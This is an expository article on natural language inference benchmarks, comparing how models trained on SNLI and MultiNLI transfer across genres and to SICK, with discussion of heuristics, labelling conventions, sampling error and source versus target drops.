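# Genre Transfer and Heuristic Tests in Natural Language Inference: MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI

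## Natural language inference and the rival explanations of failure

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which the label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely incorrect, and neutral otherwise. Older papers call the same task recognizing textual entailment.

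The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise doesn't establish whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed these examples to the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), as described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

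Researchers mostly use natural language inference (NLI) to test language understanding. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) gives the usual reason, which is that a translation or dialogue system must solve several hard problems at once, while an NLI system has little to do except represent what two sentences mean. The paper introduced the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) as the successor to SNLI, and the two became the standard datasets for training and testing NLI systems.

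Models that do well on those test sets have often done badly on other corpora, on HANS (template sentences meant to defeat shortcuts), and on ANLI (pairs that people wrote to fool a trained model). A model may score badly because the text is of an unfamiliar kind, because the model learned a rule of thumb that happened to work on the training pairs, or because the people who labelled the two datasets meant different things by "contradiction". The cause matters because more varied training text would help with unfamiliar writing but not with a disagreement over definitions.

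### How workers wrote the pairs

Bowman and colleagues needed far more data than existed, since the earlier textual entailment challenges had each supplied fewer than a thousand examples. They took their premises from Flickr30k, a collection of literal captions that crowd workers had written for photographs. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one caption without the photograph and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions let workers use the caption and their general knowledge of the world. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way, split almost evenly among the three labels.

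SNLI workers were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, and most training pairs were never labeled by anyone else. For about a tenth of the corpus, including every development and test pair, Bowman and colleagues had four other workers each choose a label. Any label with at least three of the five votes, counting the original label, became the gold label, which is treated as correct. About 2% of the checked pairs had no such majority, and experimenters normally drop them. That is why *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) evaluates on 9,824 of the original 10,000 SNLI test pairs.

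All five votes agreed on 58.3% of the checked pairs. Agreement was highest for contradiction, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.77, followed by entailment at 0.72 and neutral at 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) plausibly suggests that neutral scored lowest because it is a leftover category, which includes pairs on unrelated topics, pairs where the hypothesis is merely more specific than the premise, and pairs where something about how people use language blocks the inference.

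Some of the labels would not hold under strict logic. One SNLI premise describes a soccer game with "multiple males playing", and all five annotators agreed that it entails "Some men are playing a sport", although the males could be boys. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls labelling by annotator vote "entailment by democracy". This is a reasonable way to study how people ordinarily draw inferences, but it provides no independent standard for judging whether the majority is wrong.

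Williams and colleagues kept the procedure but took their premises from ten genres, including government reports, telephone conversations and fiction. Five of the ten appear only in the development and test data. Each worker again wrote three hypotheses per premise, now one that was "definitely correct" about the situation or event in the line, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The prompt had five versions to suit the genres. In all, 387 workers produced 433,000 pairs, and each development and test pair was relabelled by four of them. To encourage accurate relabelling, the researchers labelled 1% of those pairs themselves and paid a one-dollar bonus whenever a worker's label matched theirs.

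MultiNLI's creators had expected trouble with abstract prose, where it can be unclear whether two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues had pointed out that "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if both are about the same boat. Otherwise, the pair is neutral. If readers never assume that two sentences share an event, almost the only contradictions left involve sweeping universal claims. But always assuming it makes a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradict one about somebody's lunch. The problem is small for captions because both sentences describe one photograph, so a worker can take "a dog" to be the same dog. Sentences from government reports have no shared photograph to identify what they refer to.

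The MultiNLI workers agreed about as often as the SNLI workers had. They were unanimous on 58.2% of pairs, and individual votes matched the gold label 88.7% of the time, against 89.0% for SNLI. Williams and colleagues concluded that their annotators shared a single definition of the task. That seems right for MultiNLI alone, but the similar agreement rates are weaker evidence that the two corpora share a definition, because two groups can each be consistent and still differ from one another. Testing that directly would require a single group to label pairs from both corpora, though the near-identical instructions make a large difference unlikely.

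### Training and the kinds of model

A model learns the task from labelled pairs. A test is in-distribution if its pairs are a random sample from the same collection, and out-of-distribution if they come from somewhere else. A high in-distribution score shows that the model can predict the labels in that collection, but it may do so by some means other than inference.

The oldest relevant models are bag-of-words models, which ignore word order. The simplest version represents each word as a list of numbers, adds up the lists for each sentence, and passes the two sums to a classifier. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" therefore have the same sum. A more refined version, the decomposable attention model, matches words in the hypothesis with words in the premise, but still ignores their order. Recurrent models process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. The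 most common one in this literature, ESIM (the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model), processes each sentence in both directions and also aligns words between the two sentences. The versions that Williams and colleagues trained start from ready-made word vectors and have to learn nearly everything about sentences from the NLI pairs.

A pretrained network first learns from a large body of unlabelled text, typically by predicting hidden words. Fine-tuning then trains it further on labelled examples of one task, with a small added component that outputs the labels. The standard example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is a transformer, a network that relates all the words of its input to one another at once instead of processing them in order. RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, keeps BERT's basic design but was pretrained for longer on more text.

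Prompted language models are used without fine-tuning. The user describes the task in words, with a few solved examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot), and the model completes the text. The prompt in *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026), for instance, tells the model that it is an expert in NLI and asks it to assign a premise and hypothesis to one of the three categories. In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests are hard to tell apart in this setup, because there is no NLI training set to compare the test set with, and the pretraining text may already contain the test pairs. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of how researchers test generalisation, remarked that studies of how training and test data relate in such setups were rare.

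### Three explanations and what each predicts

The same survey supplies a useful piece of notation. Write *x* for a sentence pair and *y* for its label. The probability of meeting a given pair with a given label factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) says which pairs turn up and p(y | x) says how people label a pair once it has turned up. A new test set can differ from the training set in either factor, or in both.

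Genre shift changes only p(x), the distribution of inputs. A model trained on inference from image captions is tested on telephone transcripts, which contain run-on sentences and false starts, but the labelling rule stays the same. If unfamiliar writing is the only problem, errors should rise across all three labels, because nothing about telephone speech is specific to one of them. The loss in accuracy should also disappear once telephone transcripts are added to the training data.

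A heuristic is a rule that gives the right label on most training pairs without being a valid inference. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) explains that models learn such rules because training rewards correct outputs, which leaves little pressure to learn anything deeper when a shallow rule is usually correct. Its example is a model that predicts contradiction whenever the word "not" appears. The way workers write hypotheses makes such rules possible, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) linked negation and vague wording to particular labels.

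The heuristic account makes a more precise prediction than the genre account. If a model follows only a heuristic that gives the right label on a fraction *q* of the test pairs, its accuracy is exactly *q*. It gets every pair right where the heuristic works and every other pair wrong, however familiar the text. Real models may not follow a heuristic so strictly, but their errors should still be concentrated where it gives the wrong label. An experimenter can therefore raise or lower accuracy just by choosing which pairs to include. The average can also mislead. If the heuristic works on half the pairs, the model scores 50%, which looks like guessing unless the two halves are scored separately.

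*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) describes a test of this sort by Naik and colleagues, who appended "and false is not true" to hypotheses. The addition doesn't change what the hypotheses mean, but a model that has learned to associate negation with contradiction should start labeling them as contradictions.

The remaining explanation is that p(y | x) changes. Two groups of annotators would label the same pair differently, so the model is tested against labeling rules it wasn't trained on. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018) gives an example from SICK, an older corpus of about ten thousand pairs assembled largely by automatic means. In one sentence a young child runs over fallen leaves, and in the other a young child lies on a gravel road. SICK labels the pair neutral, presumably because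 there could be two children. Under SNLI's convention, both sentences describe the same photograph, so they contradict each other because the child cannot be doing both. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that SICK uses a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to the one used in logic, though they base this on a small sample of model errors.

A mismatch like that should make a model systematically confuse particular labels in one direction. A model trained on SNLI should label many of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions, while pairs on which the conventions agree should be unaffected. A better model wouldn't help, because one that had learned SNLI's conventions perfectly would give the "wrong" answer about the two children every time. Conventions can also differ in other ways, such as how much background knowledge an entailment may rely on. *Entailed Between the Lines* puts the share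 of entailments that need some step beyond the explicit wording at about 9% in SNLI and under 4% in MultiNLI, though this may reflect what workers chose to write more than any difference in the rules. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) observes that most NLI research assumes one true label per pair, even where annotators within a single corpus frequently disagree.

(The vocabulary is a trap here. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls a change in p(y | x) "label shift". *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the same words for a change in how common each label is, with p(x | y) fixed.)

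The explanations make overlapping predictions. In the notation above, a test set aimed at a heuristic also changes p(x), and the survey classifies HANS as this kind of shift. It differs from genre shift in where the errors fall. Heuristics and conventions can both produce lopsided confusion between labels, but one can tell them apart by examining the errors within a single label. Errors from a heuristic follow the surface cue and should disappear when an experimenter rewrites the pair without it. Errors from a convention should remain after the rewriting, and people who labelled the training corpus would make them too.

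### When the new test is simply harder

This applies only if there is a loss to explain, and a lower score on a new test set doesn't establish one. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for shifts between training and test data, gives the example of software that finds heads of wheat in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to pick out. A detector trained on European fields might therefore do worse on North American ones, but it might also have done worse on them if it had been trained on North American fields.

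The remedy is to hold the test set fixed and vary the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on corpus A scores 90% on A's test set and 70% on B's. If the same architecture, trained on the same amount of data from B, scores 75% on B's test set, then 15 of the 20 points lost come from B being harder and five from training on A instead of B. This comparison matters for SNLI and MultiNLI because MultiNLI premises are longer, averaging 22 words to SNLI's 14, and cover far more than visible scenes.

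*WILDS* notes that there is seldom enough labelled data from the new source to train a model on that source alone. For four of the ten datasets in its main comparison, it trains on a mixture of old and new data instead, and for the other six it uses comparisons that do not hold the test set fixed. SNLI and MultiNLI are unusual in both being large enough for the full comparison. But training on a new corpus teaches a model that corpus's genre, its labelling convention and any shortcuts its workers left behind, so a recovery in accuracy does not show which of these the model had lacked. MultiNLI's own division by genre isolates the effect of genre better, because one group of workers wrote the examples on both sides under nearly the same instructions.

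For test sets that are too small to train on in full, Liu and colleagues proposed a procedure that needs less data. They briefly fine-tune a trained model on a few examples from the new set, then test it on both the old set and the new one. If the new score rises to match the old one and the old score holds steady, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the model. If the old score falls, the two datasets conflict. Incompatible labelling conventions should produce this result, because the model has to unlearn the old convention to learn the new one. An unfamiliar genre and a shallow heuristic both count as gaps in the training data, so the procedure can't easily distinguish them.

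It can also make the model look more capable than it is. One set that Liu and colleagues examined is supposed to test numerical reasoning. In 35% of its pairs the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs are neutral. A model could recover most of its score by learning a few such regularities, without doing any arithmetic.

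## Matched and mismatched genres in MultiNLI

MultiNLI has a built-in test for genre shift because Williams and colleagues released training pairs for only five of its ten genres. A model's matched score is its accuracy on those five genres, and its mismatched score is its accuracy on the other five. The same workers wrote the hypotheses for both sets, so a lower mismatched score should come from the text being unfamiliar or harder.

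Nine of the ten sources come from the Open American National Corpus, a free collection of American speech and writing. The researchers compiled the tenth, fiction, from freely available stories, including some by Isaac Asimov and Agatha Christie.

| Genre | Source of the premises | Training pairs | Annotator agreement | ESIM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Stories published 1912–2010 | 77,348 | 89.4% | 73.0% |
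| Government | Reports, speeches and press releases | 77,350 | 87.4% | 74.8% |
| Slate | Magazine articles on popular culture, 1996–2000 | 77,306 | 87.1% | 67.9% |
| Telephone | Transcribed calls, 1990–91 | 83,348 | 88.3% | 72.2% |
| Travel | Berlitz travel guides | 77,350 | 89.9% | 73.7% |
| 9/11 | Report of the US commission on the attacks | 0 | 90.1% | 71.9% |
| Face-to-face | Transcribed conversations in person | 0 | 89.5% | 71.2% |
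| Letters | Charity fundraising letters | 0 | 90.1% | 74.7% |
| OUP | Oxford University Press books on textiles and child development | 0 | 88.1% | 71.7% |
| Verbatim | Short pieces on linguistics for general readers | 0 | 87.3% | 71.9% |

Agreement is the share of individual votes that match the gold label. Each genre has 2,000 development pairs and 2,000 test pairs, chosen at random, so the matched and mismatched sets each have 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs. No premise appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets. The test labels are not public, so researchers have to submit predictions to a website for scoring, which is one reason many papers report development scores instead.

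The genres read differently. One face-to-face premise is, in full, "Met my first girlfriend that way", while one from the 9/11 report describes a Boston controller receiving a third transmission from American 11. Even the two spoken genres differ. An automatic parser analysed 91% of the face-to-face premises as complete sentences but only 71% of the telephone ones. Williams and colleagues suspect the telephone figure is lower because people interrupt each other more when they can't see each other.

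### Scores on the two halves

Williams and colleagues trained three models on the five training genres. Their bag-of-words model scored 64.8% on the matched test set and 64.5% on the mismatched one. A BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions, scored 66.9% on both. ESIM scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched one. Always guessing the most common label would score about 36%. Williams and colleagues expected the gap between matched and mismatched scores to become more noticeable once better models fitted the training genres more closely.

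*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes the first chance to check, a competition held the same year at a workshop on sentence representations. The rules required each system to turn each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before comparing the two. This ruled out ESIM, which aligns words across the pair. The organisers wanted to compare how well systems represent a sentence, and they thought much of the difference between systems that align words came from how they do the alignment.

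Five teams made seven submissions, all built on BiLSTMs. The best was an ensemble (several models whose predictions are combined) by Chen and colleagues, which scored 74.9% on both halves. Four of the seven submissions did slightly better on the unseen genres than on the familiar ones, and two did equally well on both. Only the best single model, by Nie and Bansal, did worse, with 74.5% matched and 73.5% mismatched. Nangia and colleagues were surprised that the systems generally did as well on unseen genres, and concluded that they had probably learned fairly general ways of extracting meaning.

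They also checked whether the systems still distinguished genres. For each of a thousand sentences from the matched test set, they found the test sentence that the system represented with the most similar list of numbers. It came from the same genre between 55% and 74% of the time, depending on the system, compared with about 20% by chance. The figures are somewhat inflated because the nearest sentence was often the premise or a hypothesis from the same group, which always has the same genre. Still, a system's representations can apparently reflect genre even when it does just as well on a genre it has never trained on.

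Pretrained models raised both matched and mismatched scores by nearly twenty points, and the two remained close. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reported development scores for three pretrained transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Each model's mismatched score was at most 0.4 points below its matched score, whichever training data it used.

In *MaBERT*, Kim and Park (2026) reported scores on both the matched and mismatched halves for six encoders, which are pretrained networks of BERT's general type. Their own design, MaBERT, mixes transformer layers with layers that process the words in sequence. They pretrained all six encoders in the same way on books and Wikipedia, and averaged each score over five random seeds. All six scored 0.1 to 0.4 points higher on the mismatched half.

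| Model | Reported by | Matched | Mismatched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Williams and colleagues | 64.8% | 64.5% | 0.3 |
| BiLSTM | Williams and colleagues | 66.9% | 66.9% | 0.0 |
| ESIM | Williams and colleagues | 72.3% | 72.1% | 0.2 |
| Best RepEval ensemble | Nangia and colleagues | 74.9% | 74.9% | 0.0 |
| BERT | Nie and colleagues | 86.7% | 86.4% | 0.3 |
| XLNet | Nie and colleagues | 89.6% | 89.4% | 0.2 |
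| RoBERTa | Nie and colleagues | 90.8% | 90.6% | 0.2 |
| DeBERTa, pretrained by Kim and Park | Kim and Park | 83.8% | 84.2% | −0.4 |
| MaBERT | Kim and Park | 83.5% | 83.7% | −0.2 |

Some researchers no longer report the halves separately. *UltraBERT* (2026) gives one MultiNLI figure per model, and the larger version of Ettin, a recent encoder, scores about 91%. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) uses only the matched half, as a measure of in-domain performance. Judging by the table, reporting a single figure probably loses little information.

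### Sampling error

A gap of 0.2 points is too small to mean anything with test sets of this size. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test set is a random sample of *n* pairs, the measured accuracy varies from sample to sample with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an accuracy of 91% on 10,000 pairs is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 10,000), or about 0.29 points. The two halves contain different pairs, so their sampling errors are independent, and the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 0.4 points. An observed gap of 0.2 points is half a standard error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 point on unseen genres to a gain of about 0.6. The researchers would have needed about 160,000 pairs in each half to distinguish a gap of 0.2 points from zero.

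Standard errors are larger for weaker models, because *p*(1 − *p*) grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. They were also larger in the final RepEval ranking because it used only three quarters of the test pairs. The standard error of the difference there was about 0.7 points, so even Nie and Bansal's one-point gap could easily be chance.

In nine of the eleven training set-ups that Nie and colleagues tried, the matched score was slightly higher than the mismatched one. This agreement doesn't establish a real gap, because all eleven set-ups used the same 20,000 development pairs. If the matched half happened to include slightly easier pairs, the difference would appear in every model's scores, and testing more models wouldn't average it away. The six encoders of Kim and Park tended to score higher on the mismatched half, and their individual scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation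 of more than a point.

### Differences within the matched half

Accuracy differs much more between genres than between the matched and mismatched halves. ESIM scored 74.8% on Government and 67.9% on Slate, although it had trained on about 77,000 pairs from each. With 2,000 test pairs per genre, that 6.9-point difference is nearly five standard errors. ESIM also did worse on Slate than on any of the five genres it had not trained on, where its lowest score was 71.2%, on Face-to-face.

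The bag-of-words model also did worst on Slate, and so did a later model from before BERT. *Progressive Memory Banks for Incremental Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports that a model trained on all five genres together scored 63.8 on Slate and 73.3 on Government. The exception is the BiLSTM baseline whose scores Nangia and colleagues broke down by genre. It did better on Slate than on the other four training genres, and its scores on all ten genres ranged only from 66.4% to 68.5%, about the range that sampling error alone would produce if all ten were equally hard. These scores are difficult to reconcile with the other results, but the other models agree well enough that Slate is probably harder.

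Williams and colleagues attribute this to the range of topics and constructions in Slate's articles. Neither annotator disagreement nor premise length explains it. Annotators agreed least often on Slate, at 87.1%, but agreement was almost as low on Government, where ESIM did best. Slate's premises are also shorter than Government's, averaging 21 words compared with 24.

The two halves may differ in difficulty, because nobody balanced their genres for it. Slate lowers ESIM's matched average. Without it, the average over the remaining training genres would be 73.4%, about a point above the average on the unseen genres. Annotators also agreed slightly more often on the mismatched half (89.0% on average, against 88.4%), which hints that its pairs may be a little clearer. Easier pairs in the mismatched half could therefore be offsetting a small penalty for unfamiliar text.

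The sampling error worked out above also treats the ten genres as fixed. For predicting how a model would handle an eleventh genre, there are only five unseen genres to go on. Judging by the spread of ESIM's scores within each half, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is then about 1.3 points instead of 0.6. With an error that large, the ESIM results can't rule out a typical loss of two points on new genres.

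### How unfamiliar the unseen genres are

The matched and mismatched sets differ less than their names suggest, because workers received the same writing instructions for three of the five unseen genres as for some training genres. They saw one prompt for Slate, Government, Travel, OUP and Verbatim, and another for the two spoken genres. Letters and 9/11 were the only unseen genres with their own prompts, and ESIM did at least as well on them as on the other three. If workers' writing habits gave labels away in their hypotheses, a model could exploit those habits equally well in both sets.

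Some of the unseen text also resembles text in the training set. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which tried adding the genre's name to the input of a Burmese model, needed a training genre to stand in for each unseen one. It relabelled Face-to-face as Telephone, for example, because the two seemed close enough. A model trained on phone calls, government reports, novels, magazine articles and travel guides has also had practice with a wide range of English. The near-zero gap is good evidence that such a model can handle another genre of American English when the same people write the hypotheses, but much weaker evidence of how a model trained on only one kind of text would perform.

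### Training on one genre

Williams and colleagues trained a separate copy of the bag-of-words model on each of the five training genres. On each of these genres, the copy trained on it did best, so training on the test genre helps, but a similar genre could work nearly as well. The copy trained on Telephone scored 63% on Face-to-face, nearly a percentage point more than it scored on Telephone.

The single-genre model trained on Slate did best on 9/11 and Verbatim, scoring 55.6% and 57.2%. The bag-of-words model trained on all five genres scored 63.2% and 62.7%. Some of that improvement presumably comes from the variety of genres, but the full training set is also about five times as large, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

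Pretrained models seem to need genre variety much less. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned four pretrained models on the Telephone genre alone and tested them on Telephone, Letters and Face-to-face. The weakest of the four, DistilBERT, is a compressed version of BERT.

| Model trained on Telephone | Telephone | Letters | Face-to-face |
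|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 77.5% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| BERT Base | 81.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| BERT Large | 84.0% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| RoBERTa | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.4% |

Only DistilBERT lost more than a point on either new genre. With 2,000 pairs per genre, the standard error of each difference would be about 0.9 to 1.3 points, so none of these gaps is clearly different from zero. Letters is the more demanding test because it is written text and the training data was only transcribed speech. RoBERTa's 90.0% on Letters is close to the 90.6% it reached on the whole mismatched half after training on all of MultiNLI and SNLI.

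Hendrycks and colleagues take this as a sign that pretrained transformers withstand changes in the data. They also argue that pretrained models are more robust than older ones, but they base this on other tasks, since their MultiNLI table includes only pretrained models. The larger difficulty is that Letters and Face-to-face have no training data, so nobody can train a comparison model on Letters to find out what score to expect there. ESIM scored 2.5 points higher on Letters than on Telephone, even though it had trained on Telephone and not on Letters, so Letters may be easier. If Letters is easier for RoBERTa by the same amount, RoBERTa's gain of only 0.4 points could hide a loss of about two points from the change of genre.

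Using only the five genres with training data avoids this problem, because each can serve in turn as the training genre and the test genre. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, a study of seven language tasks, and named the two comparisons involved. The source drop, which people usually report, is how far a model's score falls between the genre it trained on and a new one. The target drop is how far that model scores below one trained on the new genre, when both are tested on the new genre. Subtracting the target drop from the source drop leaves the part that comes from the new genre being harder. The matched and mismatched scores give something like a source drop, but the target drop can't be calculated from them.

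*UDAPTER* (Malik, Kashyap and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter, although its purpose was to find more efficient ways to adapt a model to a new genre. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned BERT Base on about 70,000 labelled pairs from each target genre. They also report results for an older adaptation method, domain separation networks, which trains all of BERT on labelled pairs from one genre and unlabelled text from the target. The scores are F1, which is close to accuracy here because the labels are balanced. After training on Fiction, BERT scored 78.6 on Fiction, and the other genres compare as follows.

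| Tested on | Trained on that genre | Trained on Fiction, then adapted | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate | 74.1 | 72.4 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Government | 82.2 | 79.8 | −1.2 | 2.4 |
| Telephone | 78.4 | 75.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Travel | 81.8 | 76.8 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Of the four genres, Slate has the largest source drop from Fiction but the smallest target drop, because 4.5 of the 6.2 points come from Slate being a harder genre. The model trained on Fiction does better on Government than on Fiction, but training on Government would have gained another 2.4 points. Travel has the largest target drop, though its source drop is small because travel guides are easy.

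The target drops are only approximate. The models trained on Fiction had the advantage of seeing unlabelled text from the target genre, but their more complicated training procedure could have lowered their scores. When Malik and colleagues instead froze BERT and trained small added layers on Fiction alone, the target drops were 1.7, 3.2, 7.6 and 6.0 points, and some of that loss must come from training so little of the network. Either way, a BERT model that has seen one genre seems to lose a few points on others, which is more than one would expect from the matched and mismatched scores.

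That loss may be smaller for the best models. Across the seven tasks, Calderon and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned models lost less when the domain changed, particularly in classification tasks like NLI. They also found that a large source drop often came from moving to a harder domain. RoBERTa's results fit this pattern. After training on phone calls, it scored about 90% on fundraising letters.

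## Transfer between SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK

A BERT model trained on one MultiNLI genre loses a few points on the others. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested a larger change, from one corpus to another. They trained six models on SNLI, MultiNLI and the two combined, then tested each model on corpora it had not been trained on. They used SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) only as a test set because it has just 9,840 pairs, compared with hundreds of thousands in the other two.

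Comparing these corpora helps separate the effect of genre from that of how the pairs were collected. SNLI and MultiNLI differ in genre, but workers wrote the hypotheses for both under nearly the same instructions. SNLI and SICK both draw on captions, but most SICK pairs were made by rule. If unfamiliar genres were the main difficulty in transfer, a model trained on SNLI should do better on SICK than on MultiNLI.

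Two of the six models, BiLSTM-max and HBMP, are recurrent networks that represent each sentence separately before comparing them. ESIM aligns words across the pair. KIM does the same but adds knowledge of word meanings from WordNet, a lexical database, and ESIM + ELMo adds word representations from a pretrained network. The last model is BERT Base. KIM was of particular interest because it had performed best in an earlier test by Glockner and colleagues, in which each hypothesis differed from its premise by at most one word.

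Each column below gives the training corpus and then the test corpus. The MultiNLI scores are for the matched development set.

| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MultiNLI | SNLI → SICK | MultiNLI → MultiNLI | MultiNLI → SNLI | MultiNLI → SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 73.1% | 63.8% | 54.1% |
| HBMP | 86.6% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 54.1% |
| ESIM | 88.0% | 59.2% | 54.3% | 76.8% | 66.4% | 47.9% |
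| KIM | 88.6% | 61.7% | 55.8% | 77.3% | 68.5% | 50.9% |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 80.2% | 69.1% | 51.4% |
| BERT Base | 90.4% | 75.5% | 56.9% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 55.0% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 24.9 points when models were tested on a different corpus from the one they were trained on. KIM's accuracy also fell, despite its extra knowledge. Every model trained on SNLI did worse on SICK's captions than on MultiNLI's mixture of genres.

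### Comparing scores on the same test

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report what Calderon and colleagues call source drops, which include any difference in difficulty between the tests. BERT trained on SNLI scores 90.4% on SNLI and 75.5% on MultiNLI, a drop of 14.9 points. But BERT trained on MultiNLI scores only 84.0% on MultiNLI. Training on SNLI instead of MultiNLI therefore accounts for 8.5 points of the drop, and the remaining 6.4 come from MultiNLI being harder.

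In the other direction, the reported drop is only 3.6 points, from 84.0% on MultiNLI to 80.4% on SNLI. BERT trained on SNLI scores 90.4% on the same SNLI test, so training on MultiNLI instead lowers SNLI accuracy by 10.0 points. The reported drop is smaller because SNLI is the easier test.

SNLI to MultiNLI: 14.9 = 8.5 + 6.4

MultiNLI to SNLI: 3.6 = 10.0 − 6.4

The same-test losses of 8.5 and 10.0 points are target drops, which can be worked out for the other five models too.

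| Model | SNLI → MultiNLI, source drop | SNLI → MultiNLI, target drop | MultiNLI → SNLI, source drop | MultiNLI → SNLI, target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 30.4 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 22.3 |
| HBMP | 30.3 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 21.3 |
| ESIM | 28.8 | 17.6 | 10.4 | 21.6 |
| KIM | 26.9 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 24.4 | 16.0 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| BERT Base | 14.9 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 10.0 |

For every model, transfer from SNLI to MultiNLI looks much worse by source drop, but transfer from MultiNLI to SNLI is worse by target drop. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took the source drops as a sign that training on several genres helps. The target drops don't support that. They don't show that MultiNLI is the worse training set either, because SNLI has 40% more training pairs, which should help the model trained on SNLI on both tests. The extra data might explain the gap between the two target drops for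 BERT, which is only 1.5 points, but the older models' gaps of 3.5 to 4.9 points are harder to explain that way.

The same calculation changes which models seem to transfer poorly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis were surprised that ESIM + ELMo had the largest drop from MultiNLI to SNLI despite its pretrained component. By this calculation, it lost less on the SNLI test than any of the four models without pretraining. The drop from MultiNLI was large because the model had done so well there.

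BERT's target drops are about half those of the older models, but still well above 5.0 points, the most that a fully fine-tuned BERT lost between MultiNLI's genres in Malik and colleagues' experiments. One reason may be that captions differ more from MultiNLI's genres than those genres do from one another. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also suggest that the two corpora may contain different annotation artifacts.

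A difference in labelling convention seems less likely here. BERT trained on both corpora scored 90.6% on SNLI, slightly better than when trained on SNLI alone. This isn't conclusive, because BERT could learn to recognise captions and apply SNLI's convention only to them. But the five mistakes that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print for BERT going from MultiNLI to SNLI also show no consistent direction. In one, BERT treats watching a game on television in a bar as entailing being at a baseball game, and in another it treats performing on stage as contradicting being on *American Idol*.

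### BERT's scores on SICK

BERT scored 56.9% on SICK after training on SNLI, 55.0% after MultiNLI and 59.1% after both. About 57% of SICK's pairs are neutral, so labelling every pair neutral would have scored about as well. BERT did not do this, because several of the printed examples of its errors are neutral pairs that it labelled as contradictions.

Pretraining also helped much less on SICK than on MultiNLI. After training on SNLI, BERT beat BiLSTM-max by 19.8 points on MultiNLI but by only 2.4 points on SICK. A mismatch in labelling conventions would produce this pattern.

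SICK is not especially hard for a model trained on it. In *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT Base on 4,500 SICK pairs, less than a hundredth the size of SNLI, and it scored 85.3% on SICK's test half. Measured against that score, BERT's target drop from SNLI to SICK is about 28 points, though the comparison is approximate because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested on the whole corpus. Only about five points of the reported 33.5-point drop come from SICK being harder than SNLI.

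Some of those 28 points depend on how SICK's creators built it. They wanted to test whether systems can work out the meaning of a sentence from its parts, without needing facts about particular people or places. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) explains that they took descriptions of photographs and short videos, removed complications such as names, dates and numbers, and rewrote each sentence in up to three ways. For example, "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" became a sentence with a similar meaning ("A sea turtle is hunting for food"), an opposite ("A sea turtle is not hunting for fish") and a sentence with many of the same words but a different meaning ("A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea"). They then paired the rewritten sentences with the originals and added some pairs of unrelated sentences.

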